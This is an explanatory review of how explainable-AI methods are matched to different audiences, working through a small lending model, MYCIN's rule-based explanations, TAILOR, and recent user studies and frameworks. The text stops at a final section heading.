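# Matching AI explanations to the people who use them: technical detail, simplified forms and counterfactuals

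## What an explanation can show, to whom, and how understanding is measured

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that looks for ways to show people how an AI system arrives at its outputs. Its methods range from printing a model's equation to charting the inputs that mattered. Human-centred XAI, a branch of the field, starts from what the person receiving the explanation already knows and wants to do next. Many of its researchers think technical readers should see the model itself and other people need something simpler. Whether they are right depends on what each kind of explanation contains, who reads it, and what counts as understanding.

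### One refusal, six explanations

A small invented lending model makes the differences easy to see. It computes a score from two facts about an applicant:

score = 0.04 × income in thousands − 0.5 × number of missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 1.0 or more. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and one missed payment scores 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the lender refuses the loan. It could explain that refusal in at least six ways.

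| Form | What the applicant reads | What it reveals | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | The formula above and the threshold of 1.0 | How to work out the result for any applicant | Any hint of what to look at first; the reader does the arithmetic |
| Feature importance | "Compared with an average applicant: income −0.4, missed payment −0.5" | How far each input pulled this score down | The threshold, and how much change would be enough |
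| Rule | "We refuse applicants who earn under 37,500 and have missed a payment" | A whole group who get the same answer | What happens to anyone outside the group |
| Similar past case | "We also refused someone with an income of 32,000 and one missed payment" | That the lender treated a similar person the same way | Which of the shared facts mattered |
| Counterfactual on income | "With an income of 37,500 you would have got the loan" | One change that would have been enough | The other way to reach approval |
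| Counterfactual on payments | "With no missed payment you would have got the loan" | One change that would have been enough | That a higher income would also have worked |

Feature importance is a score for how much each input counted. The figures in the table come from a comparison with an average applicant who earns 40,000, has missed no payments and scores 1.6. Income accounts for 0.04 × (30 − 40) = −0.4 of the difference and the missed payment for −0.5, which add up to the full gap of 0.9. According to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, this calculation gives the Shapley values of a linear model. Shapley values are a standard way of dividing a prediction fairly among its inputs. They depend on which applicant is used for comparison. If the average applicant earned 50,000, income would account for −0.8 and become the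 most important input, even though the model and the refused applicant were unchanged.

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the model to give another output. Simple arithmetic is enough to find it here (0.04 × 37.5 − 0.5 = 1.0), but larger models require a search. "An income of 37,500" is a point counterfactual, because it gives one alternative. "Any income of 37,500 or more" is a range counterfactual.

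A causal explanation, as researchers use the term in user studies, sounds similar to a counterfactual one but names only what actually happened: "We refused you because you missed a payment." This is true, but it doesn't tell the reader that someone with the same missed payment and an income of 40,000 would have scored 1.1 and got the loan.

Gaps like this matter because readers tend to fill them. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the information that an explanation communicates from the information that it leaves unspecified, and uses counterfactuals as its leading example. An applicant who reads that an income of 37,500 would have been enough may conclude that income weighed most heavily, when in fact the missed payment weighed more, at least against the average applicant in the table. This is over-interpretation, which means reading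 into a correct explanation information that it does not contain.

The applicant can't learn from any of the six forms why a missed payment should take off half a point, or whether that is fair. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) uses its own example of a lending system to argue that an explanation is incomplete if it covers only the model and its data. It should also cover the social background, the paper argues, such as redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, often along racial lines.

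### The model's parts, or facts about its behaviour

The equation is a model-specific representation because it shows the model's own parts, which in other systems might be rules, a decision tree or weights. The remaining forms are abstract representations, which leave out the parts and give selected facts about the model's behaviour, such as which inputs mattered or what would change the output.

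The same sentence can be an abstract explanation of one model and a description of how another actually works. The rule in the table is abstract because the lending model contains no rules, only a formula from which someone could derive one. In a program built from if-then rules, it would be part of the program itself. Explanations that show similar cases also depend on the model in this way. *Methods Overview* describes a classifier that labels an image by finding the most similar stored images and taking the most common label among them. For that model, showing the similar images explains the prediction completely.

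"Model-specific" has a second technical meaning. In much of the literature, it describes a method that works for only one class of model. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, from an earlier edition of Molnar's book, counts reading the weights of a linear model as model-specific. A model-agnostic method, by contrast, changes the inputs, records the outputs and needs no access to the model's internals.

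The two meanings often agree, but sometimes they differ. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) classes importance scores calculated from a neural network's gradients as model-specific, because the calculation needs the network's internals. But someone reading the resulting chart sees a few highlighted words or coloured bars and no part of the network, so for that reader it is an abstract representation.

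An explanation can also be global, describing the model as a whole, or local, describing a single output. The two counterfactuals are local. Feature importance can be either. The scores of −0.4 and −0.5 are local because they apply to one applicant, but a bank could average such scores over thousands of applicants and publish a global ranking. The equation is global, but a reader willing to put in one applicant's numbers can also use it locally.

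Explanations also differ in when they are produced. Some models are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. Others need a post hoc explanation, which is produced after training. Large neural networks usually fall into the second group, because a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a taxonomy of methods for the computer analysis of tissue slides, treats scope, timing and dependence on the model class as independent of one another.

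An explanation made afterwards can be wrong about the model. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) distinguishes fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from the accuracy of the model itself. If the refused applicant would have repaid every instalment, the lending model made a bad prediction, but the equation would still describe exactly how the model made it.

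Fidelity is hard to establish for a complex model and easy for a simple one. Xuan and colleagues therefore used transparent models in their experiment, so that they could rule out a faulty explanation as the cause when a participant misunderstood. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by feeding in the changed values and seeing whether the output changes. Importance scores are harder to check. *Methods Overview* calls them a kind of model on top of the model, and therefore doubts that they are suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions.

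### Who is reading, and what for

A technical user has training in AI or data science. A domain expert knows the field where the model is used, and a lay user has neither kind of knowledge. At the bank, these would be the data scientist who built the model, the loan officer and most applicants.

Problems often start when one group passes work to another. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe engineers who give decision-makers a ranked list of influential variables and believe this is a transparent explanation. The decision-makers, however, want to know how the prediction would change if they intervened, and whether they can trust the data.

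Three groups are a coarse division. Dhar and colleagues rate audiences separately on technical and domain knowledge, and add a fourth group of auditors and compliance officers who have a moderate amount of both. Suresh and colleagues make the more basic objection that labels such as "consumer" or "non-expert" mix up what people know with what they need. A doctor and a patient may both be consumers of a diagnostic model but have very different medical knowledge. A patient with no technical training may also spot an error that the developers would never come across.

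It is therefore safer to ask about goals separately. Four of them recur.

Debugging means finding and correcting faults in the model. Suppose a programmer had typed +0.5 instead of −0.5 in the lending formula, so that missed payments raised the score. Anyone reading the equation could see the mistake at once, but a counterfactual about income would not reveal it.

Someone who makes decisions with the system's help, like the loan officer, has to judge whether to follow each output. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes such users as needing to form appropriate trust, which includes distrusting the system when it is wrong. A list of the inputs that influenced the output might help the officer notice that the missed payment was a clerical error, but it would not show how often the model is wrong about similar applicants.

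An applicant may want to contest a decision or change the outcome, and the two counterfactuals serve these goals differently. If the record of the missed payment is false, the counterfactual on payments is what the applicant needs to contest the decision, because it shows that the disputed entry decided the case. It is useless as a plan, because the applicant cannot go back and make the payment on time. The counterfactual on income gives the applicant a target for next year but no grounds for complaint. Both have the same format and the same lay reader, so the bank cannot choose between them by matching format to audience.

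According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), the formality that regulators and auditors want in an explanation can conflict with the simplicity that end users look for.

### Four ways of measuring success

The most demanding measure is objective understanding, which is what people can show they have learned from an explanation. A common test is forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's next output. For example, participants might have to say whether the bank would lend to someone with an income of 45,000 and two missed payments. Someone given the equation can calculate a score of 0.8 and answer no, but someone given either counterfactual has to guess.

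Subjective understanding is how well people say they understood. It is much easier to collect but can be very inaccurate. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A heatmap on each curve marked the stretch the AI had supposedly used. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more curves. The researchers varied fidelity by sliding the heatmap partly off the true stretch.

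Participants shown a fully correct heatmap predicted 69% of the answers correctly, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 62.5% at 85% overlap, a drop too uncertain to count as a finding, 54% at 70% overlap and 52.5% at 55%. Of the people with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At the two lowest overlaps, 40% and 37% still agreed, although their group's predictions were barely better than guesses. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of earlier experiments, attributes such gaps between perceived and actual understanding to illusory confidence.

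Even the objective test measures only part of what understanding might mean. Of the participants shown fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers. When asked afterwards what pattern the AI used, nine of those 23 described the wrong one and two did not name any.

A third kind of measure covers satisfaction and trust, meaning whether people liked the explanation and whether they are willing to depend on the system. An explanation can score well on these measures while teaching nothing. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start drawing Social Security, the state pension. During practice, one group got reasons (a person with a long life expectancy should wait, because the monthly payments will be larger). Another got empty statements amounting to "the best age is the one that pays most",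 and a third got no explanation.

On a later test without help, the average error was 2.52 years for people who had read reasons and 3.05 for those who had read empty statements. The two groups were equally satisfied with the AI. The advantage of reasons over no explanation is less certain. People given no explanation had an average error of 2.87 years, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance, though the people given reasons earned larger bonuses for accuracy.

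Reliance is how often people follow the system's output instead of their own judgement. More reliance is not always better. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), another survey, distinguishes over-reliance (following the system when it is wrong) from under-reliance (ignoring it when it is right).

Reliance can diverge from the other measures because making a decision with an AI's help is a different task from studying the AI. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used questions about the fat content of meals to compare explanations that showed similar plates of food with explanations that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. People who had to predict the AI's answer preferred and trusted the similar plates. People who had to answer for themselves, with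 the AI's advice, preferred and trusted the ingredient list, yet they caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw the similar plates.

The kind of problem also matters. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people worked on visual puzzles. They got 37% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after then seeing an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

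The result was far more favourable with different participants and verbal logic questions from a law school admission test. People who read explanations written by a language model answered 72.5% correctly, against 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. They agreed with 89% of the AI's correct answers. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, the best rate of any group in that experiment.

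## MYCIN: showing doctors the program's own rules

Researchers tried to fit explanations to their readers long before XAI became a field. One early attempt grew out of MYCIN, a program that a Stanford University team developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them. MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules that the team collected from experts. For example, if bacteria are round and Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), one rule concludes that they are *Neisseria*, with a certainty factor of 0.8. The certainty factor measures how firmly the conclusion holds if the rule's conditions are definitely true, with 1 meaning complete certainty.

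MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules for inferring identity and checked their conditions. If it could not yet settle a condition, it made that condition a new goal and looked up the rules for it. When no rule could supply the information, it asked the doctor. A consultation was therefore a long series of questions, and a doctor might well wonder why the program was asking some of them.

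### A debugging command turns into an explanation

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by the MYCIN team, traces the program's explanations to a tool for programmers. While building the system, Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed, in the programming language LISP, the rule that had led to the current question. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that an English version would give a physician at least a partial justification for the question. Translation was feasible because the rules used only 60 building blocks, and each block could have its own English template.

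That was all MYCIN could explain in 1973. Another member of the team, Randall Davis, then changed the command's name to WHY and added a second command, HOW. Both relied on a record of every goal the program had pursued and every rule it had tried. A doctor could type WHY to move up through this record towards the program's main goal, or HOW to move down towards the evidence.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977) follows one consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program prints Rule 037 and separates what it has already established from what it still needs to find out. It has established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch it in hospital, it probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae,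 a large family of gut bacteria (certainty 0.8). A second WHY brings up Rule 003, which uses the family to work out the exact organism.

The doctor can also question any line of the printed rule by entering HOW and the line's number. For the line about oxygen, MYCIN shows the rule that supported that finding at 0.8 and the alternative at 0.2. For the Gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

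These explanations are model-specific representations. Their fidelity is very high because the doctor reads a translation of the same rule the program runs. A doctor who disagrees with a conclusion can find the step that produced it. But WHY and HOW show the reasoning one rule at a time, so anyone who wants the whole argument has to call up all the rules involved and piece them together.

### What a correct rule leaves unsaid

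A larger difficulty appears when someone asks MYCIN whether it treats *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in the blood with carbenicillin, an antibiotic. The program answers yes. Its first choices are carbenicillin together with tobramycin, gentamicin or amikacin, and its second choices are those three drugs without carbenicillin.

In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (1982), Wallis and Shortliffe use this answer to show what a novice misses. The advice is sound, but it doesn't explain why a patient should get two drugs. The drugs have a synergistic effect, meaning they reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. An expert already knows this. MYCIN can choose the right treatment without this information, so the people who wrote the rule left it out, and a faithful printout of the rule omits it too.

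In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes finding the same gap on a larger scale when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules with a tutoring program, GUIDON. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight but omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Another rule adds *E. coli* and two similar bacteria to the possible causes when a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking corticosteroids. In Clancey's example, a user who types WHY three times reaches this rule but still does not learn that steroids weaken the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection.

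The order of the questions was just as hard to explain. MYCIN might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because it tried rules in numerical order, which was the order in which they had been typed in. A student could reasonably look for a medical reason that did not exist. Asking the experts did not always help either, since physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct.

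In *Explaining reasoning*, a review of the field, Southwick (1991) concludes that "shallow rules give shallow explanations" and adds that MYCIN gave every user the same answer, from novices to the system's designer.

### Filtering the explanation by expertise

Wallis and Shortliffe tried to fix both problems in a separate prototype. They stored medical knowledge as a network of causes and effects, and gave each concept a complexity score. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. By default, the program mentioned only concepts whose complexity was between the user's rating and 2 points above it, because simpler concepts were probably obvious to the user and more complex ones were probably too difficult. The program always included the first and last concepts in a causal chain. Where it left out concepts in between, it connected the remaining ones with a broader statement.

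Their main example is an explanation of how overactive parathyroid glands, which are in the neck, cause kidney stones. The table shows the causal chain and the concepts that three different requests would bring up. Only the last column uses the importance scores.

| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, after "more detail" | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
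| Raised cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | No | No | No |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its importance |
| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | No | No | No |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

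At expertise 3, the range is 3 to 5. High blood calcium is the only step between the two ends of the chain that falls within this range, so the user reads that the glands raise blood calcium, which causes stones. When the user asks for more detail, the upper limit rises by 2, to 7, and the explanation adds bone breakdown and calcium in the urine. The user then switches to expertise 7 and asks how the glands cause bone to break down. The range is now 7 to 9, and the explanation includes cyclic AMP and the osteoclasts.

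Selecting concepts by complexity alone would sometimes remove the main idea. For a user with expertise 6, the range is 6 to 8, which excludes high blood calcium as too simple, even though the whole chain depends on it. Wallis and Shortliffe therefore added the importance score, and the program includes any concept whose importance is at least 2 points above the user's expertise. High blood calcium has an importance of 8, so it just qualifies.

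By the same arithmetic, a full expert, with expertise 10, would read only that overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones. The range at that level starts above every complexity score in the chain, and no concept is important enough to override it. Asking for more detail would not help, because that raises only the upper limit. This suits a specialist who wants a quick reminder, but one who is checking the program for mistakes needs the missing steps and would have to claim less expertise to see them.

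Filtering can't supply knowledge that nobody entered, so the prototype also stored short notes on the mechanisms behind rules. Rules had complexity scores too, and when a difficult rule linked two concepts that the user could follow, the program added a note. One note explains that bilirubin comes from broken-down red blood cells, so finding it in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus's blood cells are being destroyed. The program then lists other possible sources of bilirubin, such as the mother's blood, to explain why the evidence is not conclusive. The novice could have learned about synergy between antibiotics from a similar note.

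All of this depended on scores and notes that someone had to write by hand. Wallis and Shortliffe acknowledge that biochemical details that hardly matter for understanding one disease may be essential for another, so the scores could not be universal. They also planned for a system that would detect when it had misjudged a user, but worked on the filter first.

### Parts for experts, processes for novices

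The filter is based on the assumption that experts and novices need different amounts of the same material. In *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise* (1988), Paris questioned this by looking at how people write for the two groups. She compared adult encyclopaedias and a Chevrolet manual for mechanics with junior encyclopaedias, school textbooks and a car manual for beginners. She studied about 15 descriptions from each encyclopaedia and textbook, plus a few from the manuals, choosing descriptions of the same device where possible.

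Most of the texts for knowledgeable readers were organised around parts. The telephone entry in *Collier's Encyclopedia* names the transmitter and the receiver, then describes their components, including a diaphragm clamped at its edges, a chamber of carbon granules and a ring-shaped magnet. *Britannica Junior* instead describes how a telephone carries sound. A voice makes a metal disc vibrate, and the disc squeezes grains of carbon together. Electricity then passes through the grains more easily, and the stronger current pulls on a second disc at the other end of the line.

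Paris concluded that expertise affects the kind of information people need as well as the amount. These texts gave beginners a step-by-step account of the workings, often in great detail, and gave experts a list of parts. An expert can work out from the list how the parts operate together, so describing the process would waste the expert's time, but a novice can't make that inference. Her finding complicates the idea that lay readers need less explanation of the mechanism.

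The texts are evidence of what writers do, and Paris only "postulated" expertise as the reason. Junior encyclopaedias are written for children, who differ from adults in other ways besides their knowledge of telephones. The comparison also did not measure how well readers understood either kind of text.

Paris built both styles into TAILOR, a program that generated descriptions of devices. It traced the process for a complete novice and described the parts for an expert. For anyone in between, it used a list of the devices and basic concepts the person already knew. If the person knew at least half of the parts that mattered to how the device worked, TAILOR began by describing the parts. It then checked each part and switched to tracing the process for any important one the person didn't know.

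One of her examples is a user who understands loudspeakers but not microphones. A telephone's two main working parts are a receiver, which is a kind of loudspeaker, and a transmitter, which is a kind of microphone. Because the user knows one of the two, TAILOR starts by listing parts. It describes the receiver in one sentence, as a loudspeaker with a small aluminium diaphragm. When it reaches the transmitter, it explains how sound waves hit the diaphragm and make it vibrate, which varies the current. For a telephone with three important parts, the program could produce eight different descriptions, depending on what the user knew.

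This describes a reader more precisely than a single score from 1 to 10, since someone can be an expert on one component and a novice on another. But TAILOR needed a description of the user's knowledge as input, and it didn't account for what the user wanted to do. Paris acknowledged that a buyer and a repairer would need different descriptions of the same telephone.

### Rebuilding the account for the end user

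TAILOR explained how a device works. When a program explains its own conclusion, the clearest account may not follow the steps the program took. Wick and Thompson (1989) argued that a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add knowledge the program never used. They proposed treating explanation as a separate problem, to be solved after the program has reached its conclusion.

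Wick and Thompson (1992) argue in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* that existing explanations suit knowledge engineers, the people who build and maintain expert systems, far better than end users, because the explanations are little more than a trace of the system's detailed steps. An engineer looking for a faulty rule needs that trace, but a doctor deciding whether to accept the advice needs an argument that makes medical sense.

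Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning, which the program followed, from the line of explanation, which a second process puts together afterwards. The second process looks for plausible connections between some elements of the original reasoning. If the program's method is too complicated for a particular user, the second process can substitute an easier one that reaches the same conclusion. Wick compares this to human experts, who remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from textbook knowledge when someone asks.

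A rebuilt explanation is less faithful to how the program reached its conclusion. Suppose a student read in a rebuilt explanation that MYCIN listed *E. coli* as a possible cause because steroids had weakened the patient's immune system. That is medically sound and teaches more than the bare rule, but MYCIN contained nothing about the immune mechanism and had only matched the rule's conditions. If the rule contained a mistake, such as a wrong certainty factor, a trace would show it, while a fluent medical argument could hide it. Wallis and Shortliffe's filter carries less of this risk because it mostly skips steps in a chain without replacing the chain.

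Wick saw a possible benefit in the separation. When a system learns a rule from experience, trying to justify the rule independently might expose exceptions that the learning process missed, much as people notice gaps in their own work while explaining it to someone else. For this to work, the program would have to treat a failed justification as a warning. A program that only searched for the most convincing story would hide those errors, and the same risk arises when language models write the explanations.

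### Evidence from users

The MYCIN team surveyed 200 physicians and found that they considered good explanations the most important requirement for an acceptable medical advice program, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. The survey showed that doctors wanted explanations, but it could not show which ones they would understand or whether they would use them to catch bad advice.

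The researchers reported little about how people used these explanations. MYCIN could merge several rules into one summary if the user typed a number after WHY to set the level of detail. Wallis and Shortliffe found that people seldom did this, and blamed the need to choose a number. Their own prototype used an expertise rating to set the level of detail instead, but they reported no trial with doctors or students. Paris did not test TAILOR's descriptions on readers either. Her threshold of half the important parts was provisional, and she wrote that only further experiments could determine the right one.

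## A proposal to give developers, domain experts and lay users different explanations

MYCIN's designers could print rules that people had written. Many modern machine learning models contain nothing so readable, so their designers have to decide what kind of explanation to produce. Ribera and Lapedriza (2019) reviewed the research on explanations in *Can we do better explanations?*. They found that it covered the purpose, content and evaluation of explanations well, but paid too little attention to who would receive them. They proposed giving developers, domain experts and lay users different explanations, each with its own test.

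| Group | What they want | What they would get | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and AI researchers | To verify and improve the system | Inspection of the model, and simulation with proxy models | Completeness tests that cover different scenarios |
| Domain experts, such as doctors and lawyers | To learn from the system and improve their own decisions | A conversation in ordinary language, or interactive charts | Tests of comprehension and performance, and a survey of trust |
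| Lay users, such as patients and loan applicants | To exercise their right to an explanation of a decision about them | Several counterfactuals to choose from | Satisfaction questionnaires |

A proxy model is a simpler model that imitates the outputs of a complicated one. For instance, a developer might train a small decision tree to copy a neural network, and then read the tree. Even a technical-looking tree is an abstract representation of the network, because its branches are not parts of the network. Under this proposal, then, even developers would not always see the model's own structure.

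Domain experts would decide when to question the system and what to ask, much as doctors could with MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands. The answers would use the vocabulary of their field.

Lay users would pick the counterfactual that mattered most to them. In the lending example, the bank would show the refused applicant both counterfactuals, one about income and one about payments, so it would not have to guess whether the applicant wanted to contest the refusal or reapply.

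### Goals and good conversation

Ribera and Lapedriza defend the three-way split by pointing to the groups' different goals and to the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of cooperative conversation. Under these maxims, speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner).

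A single explanation for everyone will break the maxims of quantity and relation for some users. The lending formula gives most applicants more detail than they need, while a counterfactual about income gives a programmer too little. Manner also depends on the audience, since technical terms that help a developer will put off a patient. Ribera and Lapedriza think only the maxim of quality applies in the same way to all three groups.

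They also expected designers to find it easier to serve one narrow purpose than every purpose at once, and easier to measure their success.

The proposal's weak point is its use of a satisfaction questionnaire to evaluate explanations for lay users. An applicant wants to contest a refusal or avoid the next one, and the questionnaire doesn't measure whether they can do either. People can be satisfied with an explanation that has taught them nothing. A bad explanation can therefore pass this test more easily than the comprehension and performance tests that Ribera and Lapedriza propose for domain experts, and lay users are probably the least able to notice a bad explanation.

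Ribera and Lapedriza support their proposal only with argument and report no experiment. They expected counterfactuals to win lay users' trust because people explain things to one another in a similar way, but did not test this expectation. They also assumed that lay users would not be interested in technical accounts of how a system works. Paris's comparison of encyclopaedias gives reason to doubt this assumption, since the writers she studied explained mechanisms to beginners step by step.

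### What lay people chose from twelve forms

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, offered lay people a much wider choice. EUCA is a toolkit for people who design explanations. To build it, the researchers searched the technical literature for forms of explanation that existing algorithms could produce and that readers could follow without any knowledge of AI. They settled on twelve:

- Three forms describe inputs: feature importance, a curve of how the prediction changes with one input, and a coloured grid of how it changes with two.
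- Three use examples: similar cases, typical cases and counterfactual cases.
- Two use rules, either as text or as a decision tree.
- Four give background: the input, the output with its certainty, the system's overall performance, and the data behind it.

The researchers then interviewed 32 people in the Vancouver area, aged 19 to 73, none of whom had technical knowledge of AI or data science. The interviews covered four imaginary decisions: pricing a house for sale, checking one's risk of diabetes, buying a self-driving car, and using a bird-recognition tool to prepare for a biology exam. Each decision came with several goals, such as deciding whether to trust the AI or finding out how to lower the risk. For each goal, participants picked and ranked cards that showed the different forms. They could also combine cards or draw new ones.

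| Goal | Forms that suited it | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Check a prediction | Feature importance, similar cases, performance figures | Similar cases with different predictions confused people |
| Improve the outcome | Counterfactual cases, the curve for one input | Many people assumed that changing an input would change the real outcome |
| Tell similar things apart | Counterfactual cases, decision trees | Some people found even a tree with two inputs confusing |
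| Look for bias | The curve for age, sex or ethnicity, typical cases, performance for one's own group | Most people took typical cases for similar ones |
| Learn, write a report or inform others | Rules as text | Some people thought the rules were instructions that humans had given the AI |

Counterfactuals did well when people wanted to change something. One participant who was considering renovations said the counterfactual card was the only one they would choose. In the bird task, where the card showed two similar species side by side, another participant found it useful for learning the differences but feared it would "make me remember the wrong thing". Some people could not see how a counterfactual differed from feature importance, because both cards highlighted inputs. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest that designers show counterfactuals only on request. Ribera and Lapedriza gave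 them a larger role, although both groups had lay users in mind.

The curve for one input is an alternative to the counterfactual. It shows the predicted risk of diabetes at every level of exercise, which amounts to a series of counterfactuals. It also shows where extra exercise stops lowering the predicted risk. One participant pointed out that more exercise would be less worthwhile for a person on the flat part of the curve.

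Feature importance was popular, with participants choosing it 143 times out of a possible 248, and all of them understood the basic idea. It also led to over-interpretation. One person saw that body weight ranked above exercise and decided to change their diet rather than go to the gym every day. The chart showed how much the model relied on each input, which isn't evidence that dieting would protect this person better than exercise.

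Participants often wanted something other than an explanation of the model's reasoning. One said the accuracy figure would be enough because they could not judge a medical analysis. Others looked for government approval or a reputable company, or wanted to test-drive the car. Some wanted no explanation when the AI agreed with them.

In 231 of 279 responses (83%), participants said that their combination of cards met the goal. But they were judging imaginary situations, and nobody had to predict the AI's next output. The cards also contained placeholder content instead of a working model's output. Jin and colleagues noticed that a few people chose a card for the facts on it rather than for its form. They warn designers against picking a form from the counts alone, without consulting the people who will use it.

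### Roles, knowledge and goals

The 32 participants would all fall into Ribera and Lapedriza's third group, yet they wanted different forms of explanation for different goals. This supports Suresh and colleagues' objection that roles and levels of expertise are too coarse to describe users. They propose describing what people know separately from what they need.

They divide knowledge into three kinds. Formal knowledge comes from study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider social setting. A loan officer might have formal knowledge of credit risk, know the bank's software well and remember how past borrowers fared. An applicant might have none of this but know from experience how banks have treated the neighbourhood. The applicant's knowledge would not count on a single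 scale from novice to expert.

Needs have three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The middle level has seven objectives, including debugging, complying with regulations, justifying a decision to someone else and contesting one. The bottom level consists of tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable or detecting discrimination. A counterfactual is only one way to carry out a task. An applicant, a lawyer and an auditor might all use the same counterfactual to look for discrimination. The applicant and the lawyer would do this to contest a refusal, and the auditor to check that the bank obeys the law.

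Ribera and Lapedriza partly anticipated the overlap between user groups. They noted that domain experts can help developers find failures, and that an expert legally responsible for a decision may need the same explanation as the person it affects. Their three formats do not reflect these overlaps.

The finer description is harder to apply. Nine combinations of knowledge and seven objectives make 63 pairings, even before counting people who have several kinds of knowledge, and Suresh and colleagues do not recommend a format for any of them. Their categories could describe the users in all 58 published papers they checked. That is evidence of a good vocabulary, but it does not show that designers who use it produce better explanations.

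Interviews give the objection some support. In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) spoke to 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, many of them in military or intelligence work. At least 16 had experience in more than one role. For example, one had trained in experimental psychology before becoming a systems developer, and several developers had also been users.

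The researchers had expected people in different roles to need different explanations, and were surprised by how often they needed the same thing. Lawyers, procurement staff, programme managers and policymakers all wanted to know what assumptions a system relied on and where it would stop working properly. Many people also wanted access to an engineer they trusted, which no explanation format can replace. Only three participants said explicitly that they wanted an explanation of how the AI worked.

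Several of the people Hoffman and colleagues interviewed preferred to find things out for themselves. One, who had worked in data analysis and software development, described changing a tool's inputs and asking, "If I change x, what's going to change in the model?" This is a counterfactual question, but Ribera and Lapedriza would give model inspection to someone with this technical background. The interviews are less informative about lay users, since every interviewee had a postgraduate degree and direct experience of AI systems.

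### Three questions for designers

Dhar and colleagues try to keep the practical benefits of grouping users without treating the groups as fixed. They ask designers to decide first who needs the explanation, then what it should explain, and then how to deliver it. They accept that one person can hold several roles, as when a developer takes part in an audit, and they define each role by people's goals as well as their knowledge.

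For the second question, designers choose between explaining one output and the whole model, and between describing the model's behaviour and its internal workings. These choices also depend on whether they can access those workings and how much time and computing power they have. For the third, they choose among numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools, or combine them.

Dhar and colleagues match explanations to users much as the 2019 proposal does. They recommend methods that trace a network's internal circuits for developers, and counterfactuals for people affected by decisions. But they also recommend counterfactuals for auditors and for professionals who use a model's output, such as doctors and bankers.

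The proposal's worked example is an imaginary hospital model that predicts which patients with chronic heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. The "who" is a doctor with little time and little knowledge of machine learning. The "what" is how much each input contributed to one patient's score, which the designers calculate with SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. The "how" is a bar chart that ranks a recent emergency admission (+0.24), low sodium (+0.18) and high blood pressure (+0.15).

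A plain-language sentence accompanies the chart but does not match it. The sentence attributes the high risk to the emergency visit, low sodium and "multiple prior readmissions", which omits blood pressure and adds a factor the chart does not list. This may be just a slip in an invented example, but a real doctor would not know which version to believe. Simplifying an explanation can introduce errors even when the calculation behind it is correct.

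Dhar and colleagues are also concerned that the hospital in their example, by designing for the doctor, leaves the patient without an explanation. They did not test the procedure with users, and they describe their matches as starting points.

### 124 designers and an eye-screening app

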